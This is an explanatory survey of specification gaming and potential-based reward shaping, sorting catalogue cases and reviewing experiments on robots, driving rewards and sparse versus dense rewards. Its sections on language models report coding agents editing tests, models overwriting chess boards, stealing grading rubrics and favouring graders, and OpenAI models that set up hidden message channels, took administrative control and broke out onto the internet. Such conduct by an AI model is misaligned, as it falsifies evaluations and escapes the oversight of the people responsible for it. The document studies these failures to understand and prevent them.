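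A Lego robot that could turn left, turn right or move forward earned a reward for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track around a curve. If every step on the track earns r, staying on it for ever is worth r/(1 − γ) from any position. Taking the curve therefore can't earn the robot more, and it earns less if the robot sometimes slips off there. The catalogue entry mentions no other reward, so the case counts as a loop. If the robot had also received a base reward for completing the course, the reward for staying on the track would have been an exploited proximity term.

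In the game Road Runner, an agent killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Like the agent that jumps into a pit because the goal is too far away, it died early to avoid what would come later. The entry gives no reward values, so dying may have been the best policy or only the best one the agent had found. A reimplementation of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned to pass forever if the rules allowed it. This may have prevented a loss, as pausing did in Tetris, but the entry gives no reason for the behaviour.

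In the last case, a simulation of artificial life, creatures needed energy to survive but used none to give birth. One species hardly moved, spent most of its time mating and ate its children, gaining energy each round. If giving birth had used as much energy as eating the child supplied, the round would have brought no gain, just as a loop brings no net reward under an undiscounted potential-based term.

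### Objectives that missed the point

The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back. Avoiding collisions was part of the task, so the penalty was not an extra term added to guide learning. The robot could exploit it because the sensors did not detect rear collisions. Turning the penalty into a potential would have made things worse. With a potential of −1 while a bumper is pressed and zero otherwise, the robot would lose reward on hitting a wall and recover it on backing away, so collisions would not reduce its total reward.

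Several other measures could be satisfied by falling, flipping or cheating with the body:

- Simulated creatures bred for speed grew very tall and fell over.
- Creatures bred for jumping were scored on the height of whichever block had started nearest the ground. They grew a long pole and flipped over, much as the robot arm flipped the Lego block.
- An agent that could redesign its own body grew legs so long that it reached the goal by falling forward.
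- A simulated musculoskeletal model hopped and dived instead of running normally.
- A four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back dropped it into a leg joint and wriggled across the floor.
- A robot arm that had to slide a block to a target moved the table instead.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by genetic search, provides two clear examples. When given a sorting program to fix, it made the program output an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another task, the score depended on whether the program's output matched a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing.

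In two other cases, the arrangement of the data revealed the answer. Networks that had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones relied on the two kinds alternating and learned nothing about the mushrooms. An image classifier inferred the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive.

CycleGAN, a system for converting images between styles, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. A map can't show everything in a photograph, so the system encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes black dots on a roof that were replaced by flat grey on the map but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

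An electronic circuit that was supposed to evolve into an oscillator instead became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It scored almost perfectly because the score covered only two milliseconds of output, during which the radio signal looked steady, so the case counts as a wrong measure. The case is borderline because the score also rewarded any measurable signal, to give the search somewhere to start, and that reward could count as an exploited added term.

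The other entries in this group include a study of digital organisms in which a researcher deleted any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent in a separate test. The organisms evolved to play dead during the test. Eurisko, a program from the 1980s, earned credit by inserting its name as the author of valuable items. PlayFun, the program that paused Tetris, got its character killed in Bubble Bobble so that it would reappear at a more useful spot. A coding error reversed the sign of a text generator's reward, so the generator learned to write obscenities in fluent English.

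### Bugs, fooled judges and the rest

Half of the bug entries involve faulty physics or movement. Simulated creatures gained free energy by clapping their body parts together or sinking into the floor, built up impossible speeds by twitching, or slid with one leg embedded in the other. Another creature, scored on how high it stayed, escaped through a gap in the simulated world. A landing program and a simulated running cheetah caused overflow errors, in which a number grows too large for the computer to store. A search for stable arrangements of carbon put all the atoms in the same place. Robots in a video game wiggled over walls, and an agent playing Sonic slipped through walls. In hide-and-seek, seekers rode boxes and hiders pushed ramps out of the playing area.

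Seven more bugs were in games or tasks. Programs made a key reappear in Montezuma's Revenge, collected endless points in its treasure room, and scored nearly a million points in Qbert. A hockey opponent vanished from the ice, computer-controlled ships built overpowered weapons, creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves, and a robot kept a wall sensor active without stacking the blocks in front of it. Two other programs won by crashing the game or making the opponent run out of memory.

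The last two bug entries involve learned simulators, which are networks trained to predict what happens next. In one, planning programs chose routes through the situations their simulators predicted least accurately. In the other, an agent trained inside a learned simulation of the game Doom moved in a way that stopped monsters from firing, which didn't work in the real game.

The fooled-judge group includes four agents trained on learned rewards in Atari games. One nearly shot a spider, one nearly took a key, one appeared to catch a suspect, and one bounced a ball back and forth. The group also includes a robot arm that found a pose that a trained classifier wrongly classified as success in moving an object. In another case, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, which made a person think the hand had grasped the object.

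In the remaining four entries, the systems met the objective within the rules, but in ways nobody expected. Eurisko won a naval war game with a huge fleet of stationary, defenceless ships. A football player kicked the ball out so that the goalkeeper had to leave the goal for the throw-in. A robot arm forced open its disabled gripper by hitting a box with it. An evolved circuit relied on a component that wasn't connected to the rest of the circuit.

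### How firm the count is

Different classification rules would change the totals somewhat. If loops and endings took priority over bugs and fooled judges, the Montezuma key, the Montezuma treasure room, the Atari ball and the crashed game would change category. The theory's reasoning would then cover 16 entries, about a quarter of the catalogue. Krakovna and colleagues call the boat's targets a shaping reward, and counting them that way would raise the number of added-term entries from two to three. Including the Lego robot and the radio as well would bring it to only five.

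Leaving out evolutionary search has a similar effect. Ten of the remaining 37 or so entries, about 27%, are added terms, loops or endings. The number of entries also depends on how contributors divided their reports. For example, the hide-and-seek entry covers four separate tricks, and one study of learned rewards accounts for three entries.

### A safe term on a faulty reward

None of the 62 entries describes an exploited potential-based term, which would count against the theory. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the descriptions rarely give formulas. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows what can happen when a designer adds a potential-based term to a faulty base reward.

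A simulated robot had to remove dirt from four cells of a five-by-five grid. It could carry one unit of dirt at a time to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The base reward was 1 for each cell that stopped looking dirty to a sensor. Osei added a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or, if the robot was carrying dirt, the distance to the bin and then to the next dirt. After 500 training episodes, the robot covered two dirty cells and delivered no dirt to the bin.

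Picking up dirt earns the same reward as covering it, but the robot must then walk to the bin before it can pick up more. Covering is faster, so it earns more of the sensor's reward. As the theorem guarantees, the potential-based term leaves that advantage unchanged, apart from a small effect of the 40-step limit. The robot's wrong policy therefore exploits the base reward rather than the potential-based term.

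To repair the reward, Osei subtracted 2 whenever the robot covered dirt, and 2 if it finished the episode with dirt it hadn't delivered. Without discounting, subtracting 1 would have been enough to make the total equal the number of units delivered. The penalty isn't potential-based, and no term that corrects a faulty base reward can be, because it has to change the optimal policy and potential-based terms leave that policy unchanged.

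The retrained robot delivered two of the four units and covered none. According to Osei, it finished still holding a third, perhaps because it ran out of time. The improvement isn't due to the penalty alone, since it also trained for 800 episodes and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei reports one layout and one final run for each robot.

### Newer anecdotes

Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them told for the first time, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They chose surprising cases and left out most staged tests of AI misbehaviour, so this collection can't be used to estimate rates either. Eighteen of the anecdotes are not about superhuman play or scientific discovery, and six of those are also in the catalogue. The other twelve are sorted below using the same questions.

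| Group | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added term | Regenerating shields in StarCraft II |
| Loop or ending | Watching flowers in Pokémon |
| Wrong measure | Collusion in training; a hallucinated character in NetHack |
| Bug | Handing over control in StarCraft II; phantom items in Minecraft |
| Fooled judge | False puzzle labels; a fooled jailbreak detector; endless wedding parties |
| Other | A humanoid sliding on its hips; GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA; Claude 3 noticing a test |

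The StarCraft II shields are another clear case, like the bicycle and the soccer robot. To help agents learn to win battles, designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that grow back, so the agents let the shields recover and then attacked again. If the designers had instead based the reward on a potential equal to minus the enemies' total health and shields, the agents would have lost reward whenever a shield grew back.

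The same damage reward would be much less risky against enemies that can't recover. Their health only falls, so the total reward could never exceed their starting health. Whether an agent can collect this reward in a loop therefore depends on the opponent as well as the formula. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude from the boat race, where the targets reappeared, that a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together.

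Without the damage reward, agents in the same game found a different exploit. They ran out of the area where the training program controlled them, so the game's built-in AI took over and won the battles. The designers changed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would count as a faulty reward, so the line between reward faults and environment faults isn't sharp.

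The Pokémon agent earned a reward for any screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. This is the noisy TV problem, but the case counts as a loop because novelty seems to have been the agent's whole reward at that stage. The agent's designer solved the problem by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

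In the dungeon game NetHack, a helpful added term led to a different failure. Researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, using an extra reward based on a language model's judgement of progress. The agent learned to eat a yellow mold that makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters appear to keep changing shape. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. The agent's recorded success rate was 40%. The extra reward seems to have helped the agent explore well enough to find this trick, but the fault was in the base reward, which was given for a hallucinated Oracle as well as the real one.

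In Minecraft, clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment makes a useless item appear without the player crafting it, and the reward program counted these items. In another case, a program that designed training tasks was rewarded for the difference between two agents' scores, and apparently learned to make the task easier for one and harder for the other.

### Language models that game their tests

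This copy of the catalogue predates the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, many of which have gamed the tests that grade them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks in which an agent could write the expected answers into its program or edit the test files. To detect cheating, they used tests hidden from the agent, a check for edited files and a language model as judge. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. These exploits are cases of a wrong measure, because passing the visible tests doesn't show that the program works.

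Games have produced similar cases. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes an experiment by Palisade, a research group, in which language models had to beat a strong chess program. Two of them, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes replaced the opponent with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models playing tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent most often edited the file that stored the board. When told not to lose, many quit the game, which avoids a bad ending just as pausing Tetris does.

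In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues discussed interference with the reward itself, which they called reward tampering. Their most extreme example was a hypothetical system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. A model that rewrites a test or a game record does a limited version of this, as GenProg did when it deleted the file of correct answers. No change to a shaping term would remove the incentive, because the model falsifies the base reward.

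*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects further cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. Cursor, which makes coding tools, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve software problems. The reviewing model flagged 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution. That figure depends on the reviewing model's accuracy. The fault is again a wrong measure, because the test rewards a correct answer regardless of its source.

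In a 2025 METR test, instructions not to cheat had little clear effect on how often a model cheated. It cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to "reward hack", and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The figures are all multiples of 5, which suggests 20 attempts per prompt. With a sample that small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

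Most of these results come from evaluations, in which the model receives no reward for passing, so they don't show by themselves that training taught the behaviour. Rogero also gives examples from training, including an OpenAI model whose written reasoning included a plan to make a checking function "always return true". In another experiment, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained the model o3 in situations where the grader's preferences conflicted with people's instructions. The model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on.

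Other language models have exploited a judge's preferences. One model, trained on a learned measure of positive sentiment, turned every story into a wedding party. At OpenAI, a reward meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so several versions kept mentioning them. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that wrote coding puzzles and labelled them with skills the puzzles didn't require. A second model copied the labels without checking the code.

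A more serious case also belongs in the bug group. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. They had already spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards broke out onto the internet.

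The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for GPT models, and that the same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. These benchmarks use different tasks, and a stronger model may have less need to cheat on an easy task but more ways to cheat on a hard one.

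## How often terms that fail the test do harm

The catalogue lists only failures, so it can't show how often a term fails the path test and causes no trouble. To measure that, someone would have to collect a representative sample of rewards in use, test every added term, and compare each trained system with one trained without the term. Existing studies each do part of this. One trains the same robot with two versions of the same terms, some survey published rewards, and some deliberately make a reward wrong.

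### A running robot with two versions of each term

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. The base reward gave up to 15 per step for following the commands. It subtracted small amounts for effort and jerky movement, and 100 if the robot tipped over or hit itself.

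The experiment added three reward terms that are common in work on humanoid robots, which rewarded an upright torso, a body height near 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. In the direct version, the robot collected these rewards at every step, up to 11 in total. The other version used the same three quantities as potentials, so the robot gained reward when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse.

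They ran PPO ten times with each version and ten times with the base reward alone, then scored every robot on the base reward. All three groups reached similar scores within 1,000 rounds of training. The robots with potentials scored slightly higher and reached their scores slightly sooner. The variance between their runs was also lower, at 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct terms and 2.03 for the base reward alone.

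The direct terms fail the path test because they reward a good posture at every step, just as a proximity term rewards being near the goal. They also changed the robot's behaviour. Its body stayed at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while robots with potentials ran at 0.639 metres. Robots with direct terms scored slightly lower on the base reward than robots with no shaping, so the terms did a little harm by that measure. But a designer would probably still prefer them to no shaping, because the robots without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected the legs.

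The two versions differed much more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its usual value. When a direct term had a large weight, the robots gave up base reward to satisfy it. The term for keeping the torso upright did the most harm, since a running robot has to lean and sway. At ten times the usual weight, an upright torso earns up to 50 per step, more than three times what the robot can earn by following commands. The potential-based terms were far less sensitive to their weights.

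Strictly speaking, even these terms lacked the guarantee. PPO discounted rewards at 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping terms because including it made training unstable. As in the navigation tasks, leaving it out adds 1% of the potential to the reward at every step. For the torso, that is at most 0.01 per step at the usual weight and 0.1 at ten times that weight, both tiny compared with 15.

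Jeon and colleagues remark that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct terms, so terms that fail the test are often tolerable. But engineers usually adjust the weights until the robot behaves well, and Jeon and colleagues also tuned their weights before the main comparison. The successes therefore show that a designer can often find a harmless weight, but are weaker evidence about whether the first weight tried was harmless.

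### Nineteen papers on driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest thing to a sample of rewards in use. It reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely, usually with their authors' help. It also develops eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

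| Check | Result for driving |
|---|---|
| Does it include shaping without a guarantee? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver would have |
| Can the system learn a loophole? | No blatant cases, one milder one |
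| Does it leave out something that matters? | Not counted |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and steering straight. The papers examined closely included eight of the 13 that clearly used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance, and only one described a bad effect. In that paper, a car in a racing game earned a reward for staying in the middle of the track, so it did not learn the fastest line through the bends.

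One reported fault in eight papers is probably an underestimate. Knox and colleagues point out that most of these papers did not report the return, so it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from incomplete learning. They also suggest that trial and error would have removed any blatant loophole before publication.

A simple example reproduces the second check. Suppose a car earns 100 for the distance covered on a full trip and loses 40 for a crash. If it crashes halfway, it gets 50 − 40 = 10, which is more than the zero it would get for staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100 makes that crash worth −50, so it now scores below staying parked. But a car that completes one trip for every two it crashes halfway would still do as well as a parked one, since 100 − 50 − 50 = 0. The penalty would have to be 100,000 to make driving worthwhile only for a car that covers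 at least 1,000 trip lengths per crash.

A beginner facing that penalty would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Shaping theory explains part of this result. If the car gets a separate reward for arriving and the distance reward is only guidance, the designer can turn distance into a potential. A crash then resets the potential to zero, so the car loses the 50 it had collected and ends with only the penalty. If distance is part of the task's own reward, the problem is the weights of the base reward, which are outside the theorem's scope.

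*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) later found similar problems. It reports that most of the driving papers it examined just add up the terms, which does not resolve conflicts between them. Many reward speed or distance travelled, so a car can collect the reward while driving away from its destination. If an obstacle blocks the road, a car that loses reward while it waits may do better by crashing, for the same reason that an agent with a time penalty may jump into a pit. Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic tool for checking rewards, and consider it impractical to search for every unwanted incentive by hand. Like most of the checks by Knox and colleagues, the review examines reward formulas, so it shows what a reward encourages but not how often trained cars behaved that way.

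### Rewards made wrong on purpose

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, replaced the true reward with a faulty one in four simulated environments. They trained agents of different strengths by varying network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. Their nine faulty rewards fall into three types. Some have the wrong weights, so they reward the right things in the wrong proportions. Some use the wrong concept, replacing the intended quantity with a related one, such as average speed instead of commute time. Others have the wrong scope and measure the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

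| Type of fault | Rewards tested | Rewards that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

Here, harm means that stronger agents earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour shifted abruptly once agents passed some level of ability.

These rewards replaced the true one, but a reward with the wrong weights is close to the true reward plus an added term. If the true reward is A + 2B and the designer writes A + 3B, the agent trains on the true reward plus an extra B. Only one of the four rewards of this type did harm, which fits the tolerance that Jeon and colleagues found for moderate direct weights. But nine hand-picked rewards are too few to estimate a rate, and the single case of wrong scope is almost no evidence about that type.

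Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested far more cases in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, but the cases were much more artificial. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The team generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew two random rewards for each, one of which served as the true reward. They mixed the two in varying proportions, computed policies that pursued the mixture more and more strictly, and checked whether the true reward rose at first and later fell. This happened in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

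Mixing rewards this way is equivalent to adding a term to the true reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so 90% of the true reward plus 10% of another has the same optimal policies as the true reward plus 0.11 times the other. The experiment therefore comes close to testing random added terms of many sizes.

The 19.3% figure leaves out cases where the true reward levels off below its best value without falling, so it is not the share of terms that are exploitable. It also comes from random rewards, whereas a designer's hints usually point roughly towards the goal. Still, the result shows that ordinary outcomes can be far from the worst case. By the standard of Skalse and colleagues, nearly all of these mixtures would count as hackable, because two rewards that rank policies differently are hackable unless one is constant.

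### Dense and sparse rewards

Several recent studies compare dense rewards, which give feedback at many steps or for partial success, with sparse ones. They mainly show when extra guidance is worth having, rather than which terms are safe, because density doesn't determine safety. A potential-based term can be safe even when it is dense, and a rare bonus is exploitable if the agent can collect it repeatedly.

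A reward given only for success helps least when the system almost never succeeds at first. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 training steps, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, but success on FlowFree, a harder puzzle, rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. If every attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains no success about 82% of the time. All eight then receive the same reward, so comparing them provides no training signal.

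The benefit of partial credit can also depend on the model. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026), language models had to put the parts of a document back in order. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewarding only a perfect order worked about as well as giving partial credit, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M it worked much worse.

Other studies compare step-by-step guidance with a plain time penalty and a reward for success. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. Over five runs of each kind, the agent learned faster with guidance than with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 100 at the target, but it reached the same final performance either way, so the guidance did no visible harm.

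In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), robot arms trained with the time penalty did better than arms trained with the dense reward, provided that the untrained arm reached the goal often enough. They even scored higher on the dense reward itself. An arm that had exploited the dense reward should have scored well on it, so poor learning is a more likely explanation for the dense-reward arms' results than exploitation.

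Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, measured reward hacking directly and report that dense rewards reduced it by 18.7% across 600 runs in environments they built.

This result deserves little weight because it depends heavily on the team's own detectors. One of them flags an episode when the ratio of training reward to true reward is unusual. Making a reward sparse can change that ratio even if the behaviour stays the same, so part of the measured difference may come from the reward change itself.

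### Why a failing term can stay harmless

The necessity half of the theorem covers only the worst case. In a given task, a term that fails the test may be too small to matter. Suppose the term adds between 0 and c per step and gamma is 0.99. It can add at most 100c to any policy's return, so the policy that is optimal under the combined reward has a base return at most 100c below the best possible. If c is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.1.

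A term can also be harmless well above such a bound, and Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric reason. Each policy is again a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward defines a direction, and the optimal policy is the corner furthest in that direction. If an added term turns the direction slightly, the same corner usually stays furthest. Past a critical angle, a different corner is furthest, so the optimal policy changes abruptly. In the five-cell corridor, it switches from entering the door to pacing when the progress term reaches about 0.27. Such switches may also explain some of the sudden changes that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt observed.

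The raw size of a term is a poor guide to how far it turns the direction. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions that lead to the same next state. Only the difference between their rewards affects the choice, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it, but adding 2 to the worse one can reverse it. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing everything that can't affect the ranking of policies, so a potential-based term of any size turns the direction by zero degrees.

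A time limit can cap the gain from a loop. Suppose a robot next to a goal worth 10 gets 0.02 for each step it stays there, with a gamma of 0.999. Staying forever is worth 20, so the best policy is never to finish. If the episode stops after 200 steps, staying is worth less than 4. The best policy is then to wait until the last moment and enter the goal, which is worth about 11.8.

Some tasks, such as the robot's running task, have no finish that the robot could delay to collect more reward. Rewards for good posture at every step can only distort how it runs, and at moderate weights that distortion was small.

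The learner may also fail to find the loop, as the small network in the image navigation task apparently did. Part of the reason is that going round the loop once can add very little reward. In the corridor, with the progress term at 0.3, a robot in the fourth cell gets 1.3 for entering the door at once. If it steps back once, returns and then enters, it gets 0.27 + 0.81 × 1.3, or about 1.323. Noisy estimates could easily hide an improvement of less than 2%.

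Finally, designers remove many exploits before anyone else sees them. A reward chosen by trial and error is safe for the learning method and training time used in the trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the system more time to find exploits the trials missed.

### When a safe term doesn't help

Designers also have practical reasons to avoid potential-based terms. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko show how a potential that ranks states perfectly can still fail to help within a normal amount of training.

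One problem is the scale of the potentials. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, other moves give nothing, and the learner's estimates all start at zero. When the agent enters the goal from a state s, its combined reward is 1 − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is the potential of s. The estimate for that move rises only if Φ(s) is below 1. If the episode ends anywhere else, the combined reward is −Φ(s), which discourages that ending only if Φ(s) is above zero. The potentials should therefore lie between 0 and 1. A designer who multiplies them by ten to strengthen their effect can make the move into the goal look like a loss of up to 9. This doesn't change the best policy, but it discourages the learner from returning to the goal after first reaching it.

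Jeon and colleagues found their potentials robust to large changes in scale, which seems to conflict with this limit. The difference probably comes from the task, since a running robot has no goal state to enter and so no successful ending that could look like a loss.

The offset, a constant added to the potential of every state except terminal ones, can matter even more. Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning on a grid where the potential was based on the true distance to the goal. They tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1, each with several offsets. For each initial value, Q-learning found the best policy within 250,000 training steps only with the matching offset.

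Here the matching offset is the negative of the starting estimate, so by Wiewiora's equivalence it cancels that arbitrary estimate and leaves only the useful differences between states.

If every step has a reward of −1 instead, the offset also has to cancel that penalty. With their gamma of 0.95 and estimates that start at zero, the offset works out to −20. This offset adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and 20 to the reward for ending the episode. Because the program also treated the time limit as an ending, some agents learned to return to wherever time had last run out. In these runs, agents learned either very quickly or not at all.

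A negative offset can help in one task and ruin performance in another. In Mountain Car, where the only true ending is success, an offset of −100 cancelled the penalty of 1 per step and gave the best results over ten runs. In Cart Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced, negative offsets left performance close to zero. A likely reason is that dropping the pole ends the episode, and a negative offset turns that ending into an immediate gain. All these terms pass the test, but some did more damage in training than the direct terms at their usual weights did to the running robot.

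### Whether the terms can be ranked

Theory does suggest an order for the terms. The table shows the most that each term can add to one policy's return relative to another's, assuming an endless task, a gamma of 0.99 and a reward of 1 each time.

| Added term | Largest advantage |
|---|---|
| Reward at every step in some region | 100 |
| Reward once per two-step loop | 50 |
| Reward once per six-step loop | 17 |
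| Once-only bonus | 1 |
| Difference of potentials between 0 and 1, without the discount factor | 1 |
| Potential-based term | 0 |

The clearest failures fit this order. The bicycle agent, the soccer robot and the agents that attacked regenerating shields all collected a reward that they could earn repeatedly.

None of the experiments compares all these kinds of term at equal strength on the same tasks, so the evidence supports the broad division between repeatable and capped rewards but not a finer ranking. A term's weight can also matter more than its kind. The two-legged walker learned to walk with an alive bonus of 1 but stood still with a bonus of 5, and a one-time bonus of 9 at the bottom of a pit can do more harm than a bonus of 0.001 for every step. The humanoid's posture rewards belong in the top row of the table, but at their usual weights they do it almost no harm.
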